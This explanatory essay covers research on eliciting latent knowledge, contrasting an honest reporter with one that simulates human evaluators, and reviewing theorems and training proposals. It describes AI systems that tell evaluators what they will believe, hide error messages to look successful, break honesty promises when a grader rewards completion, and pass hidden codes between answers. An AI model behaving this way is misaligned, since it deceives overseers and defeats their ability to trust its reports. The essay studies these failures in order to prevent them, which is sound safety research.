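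Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s had happened. The person works out how likely each history is given ω, and then answers q. Their only information about that particular night is ω. If ω is a picture of the diamond, even a person who reasons flawlessly will put the chance that the diamond is there at 96%, as calculated earlier, on both safe and tampered nights.

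The diamond example is informal, so Christiano and colleagues also work through an example in which both reporters are short computer programs. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The evaluators see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer objects from these counts. One of these objects, which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally, corresponds to a particular pattern of five live cells.

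The predictor thinks in cells. It gives a probability P(w) to every history w of the grid that fits the data. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The two reporters compute

direct reporter: Σ P(w) × [1 if w has the object's cell pattern there and then, otherwise 0]

human simulator: Σ P(w) × H(object there and then | block counts in w),

where both sums run over all histories, and H is the probability that the evaluators would give after seeing the counts. If the counts always let the evaluators identify objects correctly and with certainty, H is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is not, so the two sums are equal. They can differ only if the predictor gives some weight to histories whose counts would mislead the evaluators or leave them unsure.

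### Comparing the losses

In the vault example, the invented frequencies are 90% safe nights, 6% open thefts and 4% thefts with tampering. The table gives each reporter's average loss when the evaluators take every label from the camera's picture, and when they leave the tampered nights out of training. Both reporters answer 1 or 0 for the Brier score. For the logarithmic score they answer 0.99 or 0.01, because a wrong answer of 1 or 0 would have an infinite loss.

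| Nights in training | Score | Human simulator | Direct reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, labelled by camera | Brier | 0 | 0.04 |
| All, labelled by camera | Logarithmic | 0.010 | 0.194 |
| Tampered nights left out | Brier | 0 | 0 |
| Tampered nights left out | Logarithmic | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the evaluators label every night by the camera, training favours the human simulator, and if they leave out the tampered nights, the two reporters get the same score. Both results hold under any strictly proper score, because it rewards forecasting the label and gives identical answers identical losses. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score only increases the honest reporter's extra loss in the first case, from 0.04 to about 0.18 a night.

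More careful labelling reduces the simulator's advantage but may not remove it. Suppose an inspector corrects the labels on 90% of tampered nights, and nobody can predict which 10% will stay wrong. A reporter that forecasts the label then reports a 10% chance that the diamond is there on every tampered night. Its average loss over all nights is 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0036, slightly lower than the direct reporter's 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. This reporter is slightly dishonest, but its answer of 10% would still warn the evaluators that something was wrong.

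Errors that the model can predict do more damage. If the inspector misses only the thefts with the most convincing fakes, and the predictor can tell which those are, a reporter can say "yes" to exactly those thefts and "no" to the others. Its loss is 0, the direct reporter's is still 0.004, and the evaluators get no warning of the thefts that the inspector misses. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives predictable errors as one of two reasons to expect trouble. The other is that a model whose main task already requires predicting people can reuse that ability to answer as they would, but may have to learn from scratch how to put its own beliefs into words.

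Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), explains the point with an example of a single mistake. Someone marks a long list of answers right or wrong, gets one mark wrong, and trains an AI on the list. If the AI is clever enough to notice the mistake, the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the whole list, but "tell the truth" does not.

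Christiano and colleagues nevertheless spend little time on labelling errors, because they see many promising ways to make errors rare or to tolerate them. They also argue that if something other than the labels made training favour the honest reporter, few enough errors would not change that. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, developers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

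Christiano and colleagues consider the tie a more fundamental obstacle, because the rule the network learns then depends on gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its loss. A tie alone would not be very alarming, since countless silly rules also fit any set of training data, such as answering correctly unless the year is 2022 and saying "banana" if it is. They ignore such rules because they expect realistic training methods to rule them out. They don't expect those methods to rule out the human simulator, which is a fairly natural rule. People produced the labels by looking at the video and the plan and deciding what had happened, and the human simulator does the same.

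Testing the finished reporter on held-out labelled nights would not show whether it is the honest reporter or the human simulator, because evaluators can correctly label only the nights they understand, and both reporters pass on those. Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge would not help either, since a reporter could learn to predict the judge's verdicts instead. The difference appears when the stronger AI starts to search for plans. If training has produced the human simulator, the simulator approves every plan that ends with a convincing picture, so the search may again choose tampering.

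### Why one counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues describe their research method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would still find the good reporter. If neither reply works, the breaker wins and the builder needs a new strategy. In the Bayes-net example, the breaker defeats the strategy of training on easy questions by describing the human simulator. The authors also try better training data and various penalties on bad reporters, and find counterexamples to those too, though some are less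 conclusive.

To win, the breaker needs a case where the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good counterexample, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not, because it is unclear whether the original diamond is still there at the end. The authors admit that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but they think they can do without one for now because the model obviously knows its answer is wrong in all their counterexamples.

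An obvious objection is that testing strategies against counterexamples reveals little about how likely they are to fail, since a single strange case defeats a strategy that would work in almost every realistic one. Astral Codex Ten warns that many of the authors' counterexamples will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and adds that the authors admit it. Bayes nets are a good example, since no large neural network is simply a Bayes net. Someone choosing a training method today would presumably want to know how much each option lowers the chance of a dishonest reporter, and the counterexamples don't provide an estimate.

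Christiano and colleagues agree that any real model will reason in a messier way than a Bayes net, with shortcuts and different methods for different situations, but they think it quite likely that some of its reasoning will resemble inference in one. They also argue that it would be odd for a strategy to work on messy predictors but fail on one that uses a Bayes net, where an honest reporter is easy to describe. If anything, they expect messiness to make honesty harder to train. They allow that a strategy might keep working up to a larger size on messy models before it fails. As a caricature, they imagine one that works for Bayes nets with fewer than a billion parameters and for realistic models with up to a trillion.

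They have two main reasons for caring about the worst case at all. One is that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, when the systems can outsmart the people who check them. Developers might get no clear warning of this, and if progress were fast they would have little time to find another method. The other reason is practical. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and current models may be too weak to show the problem in experiments. (They wrote this in 2021, when models were far weaker than they are now.)

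These are good reasons to look for a strategy that works in every case, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. The objection about realism doesn't affect the tie between the two reporters, because the tie doesn't depend on how the predictor works inside. The Bayes net is meant to show that both reporters could exist, and that the simulator is simple and natural enough for training to find. The details of real networks could matter a great deal to the second point.

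The authors recognize that honesty on easy questions might in practice carry over to hard ones, even in very capable systems. They wanted a strategy that would not depend on this. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a strategy was possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem.

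## A 2026 proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Christiano and colleagues argued from a story, a Bayes net and two short programs, without defining what a model "knows". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published by Friedl and colleagues in June 2026, supplies definitions and proves a theorem about the tie between the two reporters. If evaluators grade every answer correctly in training but would make mistakes in some situation that training leaves out, a training method that cannot choose between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluators instead of one that says what it believes. The paper also contains a more pessimistic result about evaluators whose mistakes an agent can predict, and a more optimistic one about when honest answers are true.

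### Diagrams with a decision in them

The proofs use *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram is a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an extra node for the agent's decision and another for its utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives from how it is connected to its environment.

For example, a weather reporter looks at the morning sky (X) and announces rain or dry weather for the afternoon (D). In the diagram, an arrow runs from X to the actual weather (Y), and another runs from X to D because she sees the sky before she speaks. Arrows from D and Y lead to her utility (U), which is 1 if the announcement matches the weather and 0 otherwise. The diagram includes probabilities for every variable except D, which she chooses. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing D based on X.

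In Friedl and colleagues' example of judging code, the evaluator is also a node. A model labels a program correct or incorrect (D), an engineer gives a verdict (E), and the utility U is 1 if the two agree. As long as the engineer can tell whether the program is correct (Y), E equals Y and the utility rewards true answers. If the flaws are too subtle for the engineer to detect, E depends only on what the engineer notices, so the utility rewards predicting the engineer's verdict.

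In these diagrams, the observables are the variables the developers can see, and every other variable is latent. The table lists the paper's other main terms, slightly simplified, and what they mean in the vault.

| Term | Meaning | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | One version of the diagram's probabilities | Nights with plans that people can follow |
| Training strategy | An objective that uses only observables, a way to collect data from certain distributions, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one | Rewarding answers that match the evaluators' labels on those nights |
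| Robustly capable agent | An agent whose policy is optimal for some utility in every distribution of a given set | A reporter that matches every label on those nights |

An "agent" here is a function that assigns a policy to every distribution, including those that never occur in training. Two different agents can therefore behave identically in training.

To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the agent believes it to be. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

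P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where P comes from the agent's own diagram. Only the best guess counts. A reporter that puts the chance of a theft at 49% is honest if it simply answers that the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly make plain assertions and seldom state probabilities. (They add that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value, but that result is about continuous outcomes, and their own variables are discrete.)

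### When honest answers are true

An honest answer can be false because the person giving it has imperfect information or a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but wrong, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report despite having all the information he needed.

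The hopeful theorem rules out both cases. It assumes that the agent's observations settle the question, so whatever the agent observes, one value of Y has probability 1. It also assumes that the agent is capable enough to have an accurate model of the world. This part relies on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned how the causes in that environment work.

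Their proof recovers the agent's model by finding the points where its decision changes. Suppose we want to know the probability p that the weather reporter gives to rain on a certain kind of morning. We tell her that with probability m somebody will seed the clouds and make rain certain, and otherwise will leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now m + (1 − m)p, and if she is an optimal forecaster, she switches from "dry" to "rain" when that chance passes one half. If she switches at m = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. With enough experiments of this kind, Richens and Everitt recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If the agent's utility falls short of the optimum by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

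The true model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − Cδ for some constant C. Once the agent is capable enough that Cδ is below one half, it considers the true answer the most probable, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

That level may be extremely high. The constant C grows with the number of variables that influence the answer and the number of values they can take. The proof also divides by the probability of what the agent observes, so the guarantee is weakest for rare observations. A model could do almost perfectly on average and still have false beliefs about a kind of theft that happens one night in a million. Richens and Everitt's theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It does not cover a few finely tuned environments, or any hidden fact that has no influence on the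 utility. Richens and Everitt recover a model that contains the same information as the agent's policy. Friedl and colleagues take the further step of treating this model as what the agent believes.

### Mistakes that an agent can predict

Suppose the evaluator sometimes gets the answer wrong in training. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The agent's utility is 1 if its answer matches the verdict, so a robustly capable agent gives the most probable verdict as its answer. When the mistake is learnable, the agent's model of the world is accurate enough for it to consider a different answer more likely to be true, so it is being dishonest. They conclude that every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator in a training environment with learnable mistakes.

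Random mistakes do less harm here than to probability reports. If an inspector misses a random 10% of tampered thefts, an agent that must give a single answer still does best to say "gone", because the inspector will agree nine times out of ten.

The last step of the proof needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. In the formal version, a robustly capable agent is one that performs optimally in the training distributions, but the theorem about accurate beliefs requires good performance under a much wider range of changes. Without that broader competence, the fakes that fooled the inspector could have fooled the agent too. It would then match every verdict while honestly reporting that the diamond was there. The conclusion therefore holds for agents with very broad competence but not for every agent that performs optimally in training, although the evaluators would get the wrong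 answer from either.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a similar result about actions. In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can hide the error messages. If the evaluators take a log without errors as a sign of success, training rewards hiding them. More generally, training favours the policy that looks best to the evaluators. The paper proves that if this policy isn't actually the best one, it makes the evaluators overestimate its results, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or both. Developers who know what the evaluators see and believe can correct for this to some extent. The paper shows that the feedback is then sometimes enough to determine what the evaluators want, but that in other realistic cases no amount of feedback removes the ambiguity.

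### Perfect feedback

The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator is right in every training distribution and wrong in at least one other. A utility that rewards true answers and one that rewards answers matching the evaluator's verdict therefore have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training.

Suppose an agent always matches the evaluator's verdict, in training and everywhere else. Since the verdicts in training are all true, this agent also counts as robustly capable at telling the truth there. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore output this one. In the situation where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the same wrong answer, although an honest agent with the same knowledge would not. Christiano and colleagues found the same tie between these two kinds of agent in the vault example, and the theorem extends it to any evaluator,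 human or machine, and to any algorithm that learns only from answers and feedback on them.

The proof is short because, having assumed that the strategy is indifferent, it only has to show that the simulator is among the capable agents. The same argument applies to an agent that says "banana" in some situation outside training, and to the honest agent, since an indifferent strategy may produce either of them. The theorem therefore shows that the strategy could produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. The reason to worry more about the simulator than about the "banana" agent is still the informal one in the 2021 report, that simulating the evaluator is a fairly simple and natural rule.

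### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. A real training run with fixed data and a fixed random seed will normally produce one particular agent, so the indifference depends partly on what the developers know. If the developers had good evidence that their training method produces honest agents, the theorem would no longer apply, even with the method unchanged.

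Developers could also adopt a strategy that prefers some capable agents to others. The paper's only example, training until the agent passes a capability threshold, doesn't help because a simulator can pass the threshold as easily as an honest agent. A useful preference has to distinguish between agents with identical training records, perhaps through extra data or penalties. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that developers can ask it at deployment for what an ideal evaluator would want. But the model might learn to imitate a slightly better evaluator instead of an ideal one, so this approach still depends on how training generalises. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that read the model's internal state.

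The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes the problem of translating between a predictor that represents the world as cells and evaluators who think in objects. The assumption barely weakens the impossibility theorem, because if feedback can't guarantee honesty from an agent that shares the evaluators' concepts, it is hard to see how a mismatch would help. It matters more for the hopeful theorem, whose guarantee is lost when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. They also consider only questions about the values of variables, such as whether the diamond is there, and not questions about what causes what.

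The results that use Richens and Everitt's theorem also require that the agent's answer not influence the environment. A weather forecaster meets this requirement, but the reporter in the vault does not once people use its answer to decide whether to run a plan. Richens and Everitt expect that the requirement can be removed, since it mainly simplifies the proofs, and Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension.

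### Paying an agent and training one

In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues compare their problem with scoring rules and with mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, for example, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object, because the bidders' goals are fixed beforehand and they bid honestly to get what they already want.

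Friedl and colleagues want training to shape the agent's goals so that it still answers honestly after deployment, when nobody rewards or punishes its answers. On this view, proper scores are like the auction, because they encourage honesty only while answers are being rewarded.

This seems right for a finished model. It is less clear for a model still in training, because each answer gets a score that works much like a payment. The result about learnable mistakes is an argument about incentives. If an inspector paid an expert for each answer that matched the inspector's own, the expert would have an incentive to repeat the inspector's mistakes. Training a model on the inspector's verdicts creates the same incentive.

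Developers could continue training during deployment by scoring every answer there too, but this helps only if the evaluators sometimes discover the truth, for example by opening the vault on random nights. Otherwise, they would score answers about the tampered nights incorrectly, and these mistakes would become part of the training data. A capable model could learn to predict them, so the result about learnable mistakes would apply instead of the impossibility theorem. Simulating the evaluators would then be the only optimal behaviour, rather than just one possible outcome of training.

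Payment and training can also come apart while the scores are still arriving. The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With simpler numbers than theirs, suppose that a forecast of p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected Brier loss is then

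f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

An expert who wants the lowest expected loss reports 0, although she believes the bank will then have a 20% chance of a run. The only forecast that would match her belief after she makes it is 0.4, but its expected loss is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for reporting 0.

Ordinary gradient descent leads to the honest forecast instead. After each outcome, it moves the forecast in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that outcome, without accounting for the forecast's influence on the readers. The average gradient is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at 0.4. A model that starts at 0 therefore drifts up to 0.4, even though its average loss increases on the way. But policy-gradient methods, which estimate how the average score changes when the model answers differently, account for that influence and lead back to 0. So whether training leads to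 the forecast with the best average score depends on the algorithm. Developers commonly use both methods on language models, ordinary gradient descent to teach them to predict text and policy gradients in reinforcement learning.

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model with the right incentives in training may still pursue a different objective on new cases. Reward can change traits that it doesn't directly depend on. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common in training when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. An honest habit could spread the same way if it tended to go with higher scores. This mechanism favours neither the honest reporter nor the simulator on the nights when they score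 exactly the same.

Training can also produce an agent whose goal is a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and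 24%.

The experiment tested whether a model keeps promises rather than whether it reports hidden facts, and safety training might have changed the result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning can gradually turn a model into something like the paid expert. A suitable score could keep such a model honest as long as it expected a grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, nothing makes the model behave as its developers intended.

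## The case that better data or training penalties can favour the honest reporter

When evaluators train a reporter only on nights they understand, the honest reporter and the human simulator get the same score. Something other than the score then determines which one training produces, and developers may be able to influence it. They could add examples on which the two reporters disagree, or penalise some feature of the simulator other than its answers.

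Even if both reporters fit the training data equally well, training might favour the direct reporter without better data or penalties. A human simulator needs a whole model of the evaluators, including how their concepts relate to each other and how they reason from a picture to a conclusion, whereas a direct reporter needs only a translation of each concept into the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues agree that this seems to make the direct reporter simpler. The difference is largest when the reporter answers just one question, because a direct reporter then has to translate only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of the evaluators' model.

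Christiano and his co-authors worked through many ways to strengthen this advantage, and in early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published their report, ran a contest to find more. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it got past all the counterexamples the Center had listed so far. The Center then described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals, so winning a prize did not mean solving the problem.

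### Labels from people who know more

The most direct remedy is to show the evaluators more. Extra cameras could watch the vault and each other, so that a thief would have to fool all of them. An inspector could also go in and write a report. Each addition makes some latent facts observable. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. In their worst case, the AI running the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. They also think it's dangerous to depend on an arms race in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

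Labels can also come from somebody who knows more than the cameras show. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the evaluators, and then label what happened that night herself. She could exploit any of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. She thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The score then favours a direct reporter, which gets the label right, over a reporter that imitates the observer and gets it wrong.

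But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would get these labels right too, because the operator can only use tricks that people can think of. It would fail when a stronger AI corrupted the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that people don't know about.

AI assistants could help people learn about such effects. Researchers have proposed several ways to train trustworthy assistants, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly, but still see a gap. The predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, while people and their assistants would have to acquire the same knowledge by forming hypotheses and doing experiments,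 which could take far more computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The difference matters because developers may not use an honest system that needs much more computation than its rivals.

This counterexample is less secure than the previous one. It assumes that gradient descent can find things that people with AI help cannot find with similar resources, and the paper acknowledges that a good argument might refute this.

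Some contestants proposed training on a series of evaluators, from careless to very careful, hoping the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* revived much the same idea in August 2026, citing evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct. To stop the reporter from imitating a slightly better evaluator, developers can tag each answer with the quality of its evaluator, so the reporter must also reproduce the mistakes of the worse ones. The Alignment Research Center still expected problems with tags that never occur in training. No ideal evaluator produced any of the data, so a model given the tag "ideal" has to guess what the tag means, and training does not reward it for guessing "the truth".

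A simulated vault would provide correct labels even for thefts that no person could detect, since the developers would know what happened in the simulation. But the simulations would have to be realistic enough for honesty learned in them to carry over to real vaults. If the developers used machine learning to build more realistic ones, they would face the original problem again, because they would not know what the learned simulator knew.

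### When the concepts do not match

Evaluators might adopt the predictor's way of modelling the world instead of rediscovering what it knows. *Imitative generalization*, a speculative method for doing this, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions of what the camera will show, while penalising changes that people find improbable. Somebody who adopted the best change would understand the transistor trick and could label it correctly.

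However, the model that predicts best may not have a concept of a diamond. A person who adopted it could forecast the picture very well and still have no idea which of its variables, if any, meant that the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right correspondence between a model's variables and human concepts *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things that a model takes the world to contain.

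The usual example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) considers such a neat mismatch unlikely. An AI might instead predict society from principles about the spread of ideas that never mention an individual person. The paper's greatest concern is a messy mismatch, in which the AI's reasoning is made of pieces that people would not recognise as concepts. At the time, researchers who looked inside language models could recognise some of the structures they found but not many others.

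A correct translation doesn't have to settle every philosophical question. Suppose the AI describes a room as constantly changing physical fields, and somebody asks whether the chair is the same one as a minute ago. The AI should say yes if the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, and no if somebody replaced it with a lookalike, since the aim is to distinguish these two histories.

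People might easily recognise the right translation once they saw it. The authors imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but with the code and a video of ourselves that it produced, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. But the authors lack a general test that distinguishes a correct match from one that merely gives plausible answers. Without such a test, developers who search for a match may get the human simulator again.

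Better data improves the labels but doesn't remove the tie in the worst case. How often the worst case occurs depends on how unfamiliar the predictor's concepts are to humans. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes it as plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts, and says it is unclear whether ontology identification makes up 50% or only 5% of the remaining problem.

### Asking for observations that are harder to fake

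Developers could also try to do without the translation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) asks what people could safely do with a powerful predictor if they could not access its latent knowledge. They could still condition it on an observation, which means asking what it would forecast if that observation had occurred. For example, they could condition it on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the underlying fact that the diamond is in the vault.

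Developers can get closer to a fact by asking the model to predict observations that would be hard to produce if it were false. One of the paper's examples is a textbook that solves a difficult research problem. To stop the model from predicting an April Fools' joke, the developers could specify that the book is still online on other days, that reliable outlets have reported on it, and that experts have endorsed it in cryptographically signed statements. In the vault example, they might ask the model to predict what a jeweller would write after testing the stone.

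This should work well against jokes, but it could backfire against a capable forger. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% probability to the existence of an AI that would fake the requested observations perfectly, and a probability p to the observations occurring if there is no such AI. Once the developers condition on the observations, the probability of forgery is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99p).

If p is 20%, this is about 5%. If the developers ask for something so impressive that p is only 0.1%, this rises to about 91%. Adding requirements lowers p, so at some point further evidence mainly raises the probability that the predictor assigns to forgers. The calculation is pessimistic, since it assumes a forger that can fake anything and knows exactly what the developers will ask for. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is not fully true, and that this helps the developers.

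They also point out that a forecast of a bad outcome deserves more trust than a forecast of a good one. If a model forecasts that the world will look ruined after somebody deploys a new AI system, people can probably believe it, but they can't trust a forecast that everything will look fine. Likewise, a forecast of an empty stand is a good reason to reject a plan for the vault, but a forecast of a diamond is not enough to accept one. This check would catch open thefts and clumsy tampering but miss plans that keep every observation looking normal.

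### Penalising the simulator

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, the way they compute the answers might. Developers can train the reporter to minimise

loss on the labelled answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When both reporters have the same loss, the one with the lower penalty wins, however small λ is. The penalty can also outweigh a few labelling errors. When an inspector missed 10% of the tampered thefts in the earlier example, a reporter that copied the mistakes beat the direct reporter by 0.004 a night, so an extra penalty of more than 0.004 on the copier would have reversed the result. But λ can't be too large, or the cheapest solution would be a reporter that says "yes" every night, even after an open theft.

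Training could penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a model of the evaluators. The size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct reporter, however, may become more complicated as the predictor grows, because more layers of abstraction can separate the predictor's variables from people's concepts. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, and the direct reporter has one unit for every 1,000 variables in the predictor. The penalty then favours the direct reporter only until the predictor reaches a million variables, after which it favours the simulator. The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows how a penalty could work in every test on small models and fail on large ones.

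Penalising reporters for computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to work out what people would conclude, while the direct reporter can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, and this saving might grow as the predictor does. The penalty fails if the training questions are too easy to slow the simulator down. Extremely hard inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, might not help because they could be equally too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever set of training questions on which honest reporting is faster.

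Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. The predictor computes the theft before it computes the rip. A direct reporter can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the evaluators will notice anything. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs.

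The counterexample is a reporter that stops as soon as it has determined either that the diamond is safe or that the evaluators will believe it is. Imagine a robber who first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the evaluators are certain to see nothing wrong, even though he may not steal the diamond. The reporter answers "safe" at once and incurs a smaller penalty than an honest reporter, which has to wait to find out whether he steals it. Several contestants suggested limiting how many of the predictor's internal values a reporter may read, which has much the same problem. Letting each question use only a small fixed set of values would avoid it, but the predictor may not keep a given kind of fact in a fixed place.

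A direct reporter translates the internal variables of one particular predictor, so it gives nonsense if those variables change. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Developers could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables and giving nonsense answers if they look unfamiliar. The check is easy to add when the predictor is simple to describe, as a large simulation built from a few physical laws might be.

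**Consistency between answers.** A simulator that considers each night separately may give answers that look odd when the evaluators compare many nights. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a plan repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. The evaluators think this is harmless, but it leads to successful tampering 49% of the time. The vault also has an independent 1% chance of stopping the robber. The camera therefore shows a diamond on about half of these nights.

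The evaluators believe that tampering also has only a 1% chance, so when they see the diamond they consider tampering and a successful defence about equally likely. A simulator of their beliefs therefore reports each on about 25% of all nights, but almost never reports both together, whereas independent reports would coincide on about 6% of nights. A direct reporter reports tampering on 49% of nights and a successful defence on 1%, with no correlation between them. The strange negative correlation therefore makes the simulator detectable, even though each of its answers looks reasonable.

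A more sophisticated simulator could anticipate such checks and adjust its answers. This might be hard, just as suspects questioned separately find it hard to keep a false story straight. The authors suspect that some way of cheating always exists and could take less computation than honesty, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". They were most excited about a variant based on why a reporter is consistent. A direct reporter is consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, whereas a simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits. They could not yet say exactly what counts as a reason in this sense or how to find one in a network.

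A simulator's answers don't distinguish tampered nights from safe ones, so developers might reward answers that vary more. But a simulator could then choose at random among the stories that fit the picture. Many contestants therefore proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because random stories would be of little use to it.

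But a reporter can also help the second AI by using a hidden code. It could choose between two phrasings of the same answer, or use an agreed pattern of answers to questions that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center considers such simple codes almost always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that these codes defeat. Better proposals allowed only a few possible answers and required the answers to fit together. A reporter would then have to hide its code in details that the picture leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether there was tampering is also one of these details. Hiding information this way might take too much computation, and the Center calls assuming otherwise a substantial extra piece of pessimism.

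Developers could penalise a reporter whose answer changes a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting up a fake screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, yet a reporter that simulates a human viewer switches its answer from "gone" to "there". The penalty assumes that similar internal states describe similar worlds. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, inserting a "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly.

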